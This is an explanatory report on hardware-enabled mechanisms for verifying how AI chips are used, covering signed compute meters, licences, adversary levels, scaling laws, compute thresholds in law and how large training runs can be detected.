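# Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying AI Development: Why AI Chips Are a Point of Verification

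## What hardware-enabled verification is

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are secure functions of AI hardware or its firmware (built-in software) that report on or limit how the owner uses the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for them. HEMs are meant to let outsiders check what developers and governments say about their AI systems. A typical claim would be "we trained no model with more than 10^26 operations". That number comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about any system above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other rules, including the European Union's AI Act, still use compute thresholds.

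Today's AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers run the function over very large amounts of data and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers its users. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number a task requires is its compute. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. AI chips, or accelerators, are high-end data-centre processors that perform these operations in parallel. One chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers connect many thousands of them with fast links into a cluster that can work on a single model.

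Suppose a company owns a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 29 days. In that time the company could have trained one model up to the 10^26 threshold, trained ten models with a tenth of the compute each, or answered customers' queries. An outside observer would see the same building and the same chip deliveries in each case, and the electricity bill might not differ by much. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) similarly argues that beneficial and dangerous models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

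The company could open its records, but it wrote them itself and could leave out a run. It could hand over its code, data and weights, but that would reveal its trade secrets. It could also let others examine the finished model, but according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate for reliable verification by other parties. The brief lists human audits, software audit trails and whistleblower protection alongside hardware as ways to check a developer. According to the brief, hardware is most attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust.

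### Signatures, meters and licences

In verification, the prover is the party that makes a claim about its computing, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Checking is difficult because the evidence sits on machines that the prover owns. Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are meant to make those machines produce evidence that the prover cannot forge.

The basic tool is the public-key signature. A device generates a pair of mathematically linked numbers, called keys, then keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message, it runs a calculation on the message and the secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can run a second calculation to confirm that the signature fits the message. If one digit of the message is changed, the check fails. Deriving the secret key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing.

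O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme for counting compute in which a meter on the chip tracks clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip shares its public key before the measurements begin, then signs each reading with its secret key. The verifier checks the signatures and adds up the readings. A signed statement like this about a device's identity or state is called an attestation.

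A valid signature shows only that the reading came from a holder of that key and that nobody altered it on the way. The meter may still have miscounted, or the owner may have extracted the key from the chip and signed invented readings elsewhere. The signature also covers only chips that the verifier knows about. This is a problem for the claim about 10^26 operations, because it is a claim that something did not happen. Correct counts from every chip in one cluster cannot rule out computation on a second cluster in an undeclared building.

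Verification means finding out whether the prover keeps a rule, while enforcement means building the hardware so that the owner cannot break it. A chip that gives a regulator a signed count of its operations only verifies, since the developer can still cross the threshold and the penalty has to come from the law. A chip that slows down or stops when it has used up a licence for a fixed amount of work enforces the rule. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction. It reserves "operating licences" for cases such as an owner who acquired the chip in breach of export controls, or a user who refuses a check that the law requires. Verification and enforcement should be judged separately, because a government could well accept a meter that informs the verifier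 but reject a licence that lets its issuer slow or stop chips in somebody else's data centre.

O'Gara and colleagues include network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and they expect some mechanisms to need only new firmware or drivers on existing equipment. Much of the technology is already in use. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These precedents show that the functions can work at scale. They are weaker evidence of security, because in AI verification the attacker may be the chip's owner, and CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device.

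### Who needs verifiable claims

The idea of basing AI oversight on verifiable claims goes back at least to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines these claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof.

A regulator that requires developers to report training runs above a threshold has to rely on each developer's own calculations unless it has an independent way to check them. Competing firms have a different problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer might ask whether it can verify that its competitors will follow best practice and not cut corners to gain an advantage. If it can't, a firm that spends an extra three months on testing has to assume that others will not.

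Between states, the same worry becomes a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety alarm another, whose response alarms the first. O'Gara and colleagues apply the term to AI rules in general. A party that suspects its rivals of breaking a limit fears falling behind if it complies, so it races too, and everyone ends up in more danger. How much verification helps depends on what the parties want. If each would keep the limit as long as the others did, credible evidence of compliance may be all they lack. If each would most like to cheat while the others comply, evidence helps only by exposing cheating early enough for the others to respond, and they must be willing to do so.

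Arms control offers a partial precedent, since it shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections. Shavit notes that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and that states agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect how they used them. Russia likewise allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties, in exchange for certainty about American missiles. But the inspection methods do not transfer to chips, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium, while a completed calculation leaves little behind on a chip unless someone has arranged for the chip to keep a record.

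Verification has limits even where it works. Brundage and colleagues note that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A count of operations can establish how much computing went into a model, but not whether the model is safe.

### Three levels of adversary

The strength a mechanism needs depends on who wants to defeat it. In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism, including an otherwise friendly company evading a regulation. CNAS distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues use its definitions.

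In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A plausible example is a large cloud company subject to its own country's laws. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers spend substantial resources but still want to avoid getting caught, as might a state that has signed an agreement and wants to appear compliant. Shavit designs for this case, assuming that the prover breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. In an openly adversarial context, attackers spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A buyer of smuggled chips who is beyond the reach of the exporting country's courts has little reason to care.

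The protection a chip needs depends as much on whether the adversary fears discovery as on its budget. Against an adversary that fears discovery, a chip package that shows visible damage after any attempt to open it can be enough, provided that inspectors check it. CNAS accepts this lower standard where occasional physical inspections are possible. Visible damage does not deter an adversary that attacks openly, so the chip has to withstand the attack or destroy its own keys. The same state may cheat covertly while a treaty holds and attack the chips openly on the day it withdraws.

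Experts disagree widely about what engineers can achieve at the upper end. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware that would be useful for verification between states, ranging from the view that it could be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars to the view that it can't be built at all.

### How the agenda developed

Three of the ten recommendations in Brundage and colleagues' 2020 report, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, concerned hardware. They wanted industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators, at least one AI laboratory to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, and governments to fund computing for academics so that academics could test industry's claims. The aim was mainly to help developers who already wanted to prove their claims do so.

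Shavit turned this into a design for checking provers who might not want to be checked. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run that inspectors could use to confirm that the run produced those snapshots. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock and train on an undeclared cluster. Shavit acknowledges that the design does not cover training on small numbers of consumer processors, or the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. He also says its usefulness depends on large training runs remaining the way to produce the most advanced models.

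In 2024 proposals for these mechanisms focused on export controls. CNAS argued in January that mechanisms on the chip could make American controls on sales to China more precise and easier to enforce, and could later support international agreements. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to secure the hardware adequately. In the same year Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, proposed licences for chips and a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. In December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) again argued that export controls on AI chips are hard to target well. The US Congress has since taken up some of these proposals in the Chip Security Act, which was still going through the legislative process in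 April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

The 2025 paper draws on both arms-control and export-control research. It came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In parallel work, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a dedicated processor on the device that would support verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. They see its most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

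O'Gara and colleagues start from four properties that large-scale AI computing should have. It should be governable, so that access can depend on following shared rules. It should be verifiable, so that owners can make reliable claims about how they allocate and use their machines, down to particular training runs. It should be secure enough to withstand skilled and well-funded attackers. And it should be private, so that checks neither expose trade secrets nor subject citizens to needless surveillance. These properties conflict, most obviously verifiability and privacy, since any extra measurement that leaves the chip could leak. It is also unresolved who would set the shared rules. O'Gara and colleagues refer to rules "agreed by democratic nations", but one of their main hopes is for agreements between rival powers, and China would be unlikely to accept rules it had no part in writing.

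The authors direct their proposals at the few developers who train the most capable models, often on more than 100,000 chips, and would leave start-ups and academic researchers largely alone. They do not ask governments to switch the mechanisms on now. Changes to hardware take years to reach production, they argue, so research has to begin before anyone knows which rules will be wanted, and its product should be a set of tools that governments and developers can use or decline. The paper accordingly reads as a list of problems as much as a proposal. For each mechanism it gives a technical outline, the likely attacks and the open questions, and it then turns to the obstacles that all of them share and the components they would need. The four mechanisms are:

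- verifiable training and inference, in which chips produce signed measurements of the work they do;
- verifiable cluster configuration, which shows how many chips are working together and can also cap the number;
- location verification, which estimates where a chip is, chiefly from the time it takes to answer a signal from computers at known places;
- offline licensing, under which a chip needs a signed digital permit for each fixed amount of work.

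The case for putting these functions in chips rests on four premises. First, growth in computing power has driven much of the recent progress in AI. Second, chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Third, a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply chain. Fourth, AI chips are a small share of all chips, so rules for them could have little effect on the rest of computing.

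## Why computing power is used as a measure of AI development

The first premise behind hardware verification is that AI models have become more capable as developers have trained them with more compute. If that holds, the developers best able to build powerful and possibly dangerous models are those who can use the most compute on one model, and a verifier can find these developers by looking for very large training runs. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT models. Each generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-4 used about a million times as much as the original GPT of 2018. The experimental evidence for the premise is strong, but most of it comes from one stage of training, and since 2024 developers have gained a good deal of capability at other stages.

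### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. They found that the loss fell along a power law as they increased the number of parameters (the weights), the number of training tokens or the amount of computation used in training.

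Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss L is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and model size and data are suitably matched to it. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. On this fit, halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but the trend was regular across more than six orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the loss a larger run would reach before paying for it.

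The design of the model mattered much less than its scale. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. This helps a verifier, who may be able to count operations but is unlikely to see the architecture. However, the laws predict loss, while a verifier cares about abilities such as writing working attack code. Models with lower loss have generally been more capable, but the equations don't predict at what point a particular ability appears.

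The loss also depends on how the developer divides compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the fact that the earlier experiments used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment to the weights should be) for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

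"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Two developers who used the same number of operations could therefore produce models of clearly different quality, even in the period when scaling laws described progress best.

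### Estimating the compute of a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues left some smaller terms out of this estimate, including one that grows with the length of text the model processes at once.

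Meta published the numbers needed to apply the formula to its largest Llama 3.1 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, running at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would finish the job in 11 days.

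| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about an eighth too low. That error would matter only for a model very close to a legal limit.

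Using the wrong parameter count, N, can cause a larger error. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so its network contains many sub-networks and only a few of them process any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for each token in such models. Trinity Large has nearly as many total parameters as the largest Llama model but took about a thirtieth of the compute to train. An inspector who knew only its total parameter count and the amount of training data would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 30.

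Meta instead trained the smallest Llama model in the table on far more data than was optimal for its compute budget, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Developers who expect many users have good reason to do this, so their training decisions already depend on the cost of deployment.

### Growth of the largest runs

O'Gara and colleagues (2025) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI development, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, so the two estimates agree reasonably well.

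Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold each year, which helps explain why so few companies can keep up. Longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the increase in computing power since 2018, may soon stop adding to growth. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips or spreading a run across several sites.

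The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Much less is known about other leading models. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but gives no numerical estimate for eight of them, and it names 22 more that it can't rule out. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether GPT-4.5 crossed the 10^26 threshold.

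There appears to be no documented public estimate of the compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the latest part of the growth curve is the least certain. This also strengthens the case for some form of verification, because outsiders are least able to estimate compute for the models that most concern governments.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have used compute to decide which developers must disclose information. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks. Providers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold from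 the revoked Executive Order 14110 and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with almost four times the EU threshold, which is still well below California's.

Compute is used mainly for practical reasons. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes much of the criticism of these thresholds, but explains that they are used because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer has to choose the size of the model (N) and the amount of data (D) before training starts, so it can estimate the training compute as 6ND and notify a regulator months before anyone could test the finished model.

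Over time, a fixed compute threshold stops singling out a small group of developers. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hardware has already made training runs of this size much easier. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) bases its count on one month of operation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could perform more than 4 × 10^26 operations in a month and reach the American threshold of 10^26 in about a week.

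### The falling cost of a given capability

While the largest runs grow, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any particular level of ability. Researchers find more efficient architectures, cleaner data and better ways to adjust the weights. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a capability that costs C today will cost C/r^t after t years. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities, so it is worth comparing two assumed rates for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP:

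- At 3 times a year, the requirement after three years is 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- At 6 times a year, it is 10^26/216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Both results are below the European threshold as well as the American one. The original run would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. Three years later, a developer could do the equivalent work in the same time with about 3,700 chips at the slower rate and about 460 at the faster one. Many companies and universities could obtain a cluster of 460 chips, and it would be much easier to hide.

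Regulators would have to lower the compute threshold by a factor of 3 to 6 each year to keep covering the same capability. But they would have to raise it roughly in step with the largest training runs to keep the rules confined to a handful of frontier developers, as O'Gara and colleagues want. A single threshold can't do both, so a government has to decide whether to regulate a level of capability or the leading developers.

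Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the leading developers benefit from better methods too. A company with 100,000 chips can apply the same improvements as one with 460, so the most advanced capabilities should still appear first in the largest training runs. This is plausible, but the advantage may not last long. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer. On that timescale, oversight of large training runs gives governments some months to prepare for a dangerous capability but does little to keep others from acquiring it afterwards.

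This spread is partly due to later developers building on earlier work. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, notes that distillation can yield comparable capabilities with substantially less compute and might keep a model below a threshold. Similarly, Meta used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones. The table's figure of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the largest model.

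Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raises a similar difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. For the largest Llama model, this would be under 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips of the kind assumed above could perform in at most 11 days. Meta released that model's weights publicly, so anyone with this much hardware could modify it without a large training run.

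### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This used to be by far the largest stage. Developers then improve the model in post-training, where reinforcement learning is an increasingly important method. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

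Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model developed with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that would previously have needed $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI cautions that this is a rough estimate from limited data and that the reduction varies with the test.

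The article uses this to explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if it had followed the old pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the training compute of the most compute-intensive models kept growing much faster. Some of the largest training runs in that period produced models that did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

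This is the most direct evidence against inferring capability from a compute total, but Epoch AI regarded the break as temporary. It expected post-training compute to grow so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget, after which further gains would again require more compute overall. It expected "GPT-6" to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under that name, but outsiders can't check the prediction without a public estimate of their compute. The comparison also covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

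Reinforcement learning also complicates the counting. Generating an attempt needs only the forward pass, at about 2N operations per token, and the full 6N applies only to tokens used to adjust the weights. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, each token in that attempt requires about 26N operations, with 20N to generate the ten attempts and 6N to train on the one. Applying 6ND to only the tokens used for training would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. A meter that counted all the operations on the chips would include the generation, but the verifier would still need to know which model each operation was for. Epoch AI points out that synthetic data raises the same question. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

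### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve results without changing the model's weights. It can let the model produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it answer many times and select the best attempt. A 1,000-token answer from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. Producing 100 such answers and keeping the best takes 100 times as many operations, and may solve problems that a single attempt would not. The model's training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in either case, so a threshold on training compute does not capture the difference.

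Deployment can easily use more compute than training. Processing T tokens takes about 2NT operations, which equals the training total of 6ND when T reaches 3D. For this Llama model, that is 47 trillion tokens, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could well reach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025.

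In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The difference arises because inference also depends on memory and on communication between chips. The number of operations a data centre can perform is therefore a less complete measure of its capacity to run models than of its capacity to train them.

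### A first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who is among the best-known critics of compute thresholds. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Distillation, fine-tuning and inference support her argument because each can change what a model can do, and therefore how dangerous it is, with little or no effect on the size of its original training run.

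Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and propose a more limited use for it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler treat it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold is subject to notification requirements and closer examination, which then determines what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler consider several alternatives, including risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better methods. All three are closer to what regulators want to know but harder for outsiders to verify. Capability tests need a model to test, for instance, and effective compute depends on trade secrets that chips cannot measure.

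A compute threshold works for reporting rules, where mistakes do fairly little harm. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and an evaluation. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and regulators need other ways to find such models, such as a lower threshold for particular fields. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

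A compute threshold is harder to defend when it is the limit itself rather than a trigger for closer examination. Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each can still improve its methods, distil existing models and use more compute for inference while fully complying, and no later examination would correct the threshold's errors. The agreement might still slow both states, because compute remains useful at every stage. But they would have to revise the limit regularly, and verification would establish only that they had kept to the current one.

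### Verifying training and verifying deployment

Training is the easier target for compute-based verification because a frontier run is a large, bounded project that produces a particular set of weights, and a rule can set a compute threshold for it. The threshold has to apply to cumulative compute. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, for example, a developer could otherwise stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights and continue training them under another name. The verifier therefore needs some way to connect the later run with the earlier one.

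The verifier also has to separate a training run from the developer's other uses of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, so the company's total would exceed the threshold many times over in a year even if no single model did. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of its total compute.

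Owning many chips is only weak evidence of a large training run, and AI developers are not the only ones who own or rent them. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. A verifier needs to establish how an owner divided its compute between tasks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split between training and inference among the properties that it thinks parties could verify today or in the near future.

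Deployment has no comparable endpoint, since a service may run for years on chips in many places. A high operation count may mean only that the service is popular, but the count can still give an upper bound on use. The 100,000-chip cluster could process at most about 49 million tokens a second with the 405-billion-parameter model. Such a bound might help verify a limit on how many copies of a powerful system someone runs at once. Most rules on deployment would require different evidence, such as which model produced the outputs, whether the operator kept the model's safeguards on, and who was using it.

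Reinforcement learning makes the two kinds of rule harder to separate. An operator might truthfully report that most of its chips were doing inference while using the answers they generated to train its next model. To rule this out, a verifier would have to find out where the outputs went as well as how many operations the chips performed.

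## Why chips can be counted and withheld when data and algorithms cannot

Developers need three technical inputs to build an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. A verifier could try to track any of them, but data and algorithms are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 62 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. A better training method may take up no more than a research paper and some code. But a chip can only be in one place at a time, and while one party is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

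Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are both. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and a cloud company can turn a customer away. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices. No one has that control over published data and algorithms, because removing the original doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

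Developers keep much of their data and many of their methods secret, so rivals can't download everything they need. But this secrecy gives control to the developer, not to a verifier, and it is fragile because a leak or theft can't be undone.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs big, power-hungry sites. It is excludable, and it is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. The paper rates the inputs to AI on each property, adding human talent as a secondary input and the trained model as the output:

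| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable, but the contrast between compute and the other inputs is plausible. Talent is hard to quantify because measures such as citation counts are poor indicators of what a researcher can build. Civil liberties also rightly limit how closely a government may track people.

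Compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms. Multiplying the number of chips in a cluster by their speed and the time available gives an upper limit on how much the cluster could have computed. This limit can rule out a very large training run on a small cluster.

The last column of the table shows where controlling chips stops helping. A trained model is a file, and at two bytes per parameter, the 810 gigabytes of weights for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model fit on one disk. Withholding chips can keep someone from training such a model, but once the weights are public, anyone with a few suitable servers can run it.

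### What a large training run looks like from outside

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American order, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kW, or almost 1.3 kW per chip, before networking, storage and cooling. At a low estimate of 1.4 kW per chip including these overheads, the site would draw about 45 MW, as much as tens of thousands of American households.

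The run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity however long it lasts. A developer can therefore use a smaller site by training for longer, though Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months not worthwhile.

| Training compute | Duration | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 270 days | 11,000 | 15 MW |
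| 10^25 FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 270 days | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

Satellite images of a 45 MW site would show a large building with cooling equipment and a substation. The electricity company would know more, because the owner has to apply for a connection and the meter records a heavy load. Suppliers would have records of some 4,000 eight-chip servers and the switches and cables to connect them. Governments can require this information directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip).

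None of this would show what the site was computing, as with the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A 45 MW site would be easy to find but hard to tell apart from an ordinary commercial one.

An owner could also try to hide the site. Sastry and colleagues mention data centres built underground or inside other industrial facilities, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. An aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so an extra 15 MW might well pass unnoticed. A site of 1 or 2 MW probably looks much like a factory or a large office building, from above and in its electricity use. The developer could also split a run between several small sites, if methods for training over slower links improve enough.

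Detection from outside therefore works best for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 160,000 of these chips and 225 MW for 90 days, which would be very hard to conceal. But the site needed to reach a particular capability shrinks every year, because newer chips perform more operations per watt and better methods need fewer operations.

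### The comparison with fissile material

Advocates of compute governance often compare chips with the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, with the chip as the centrifuge and the data centre as the enrichment plant. Nuclear safeguards depend heavily on accounting, in which states and inspectors record who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how its owners use and dispose of it. A similar system could use serial numbers to track each chip from the factory to a data centre.

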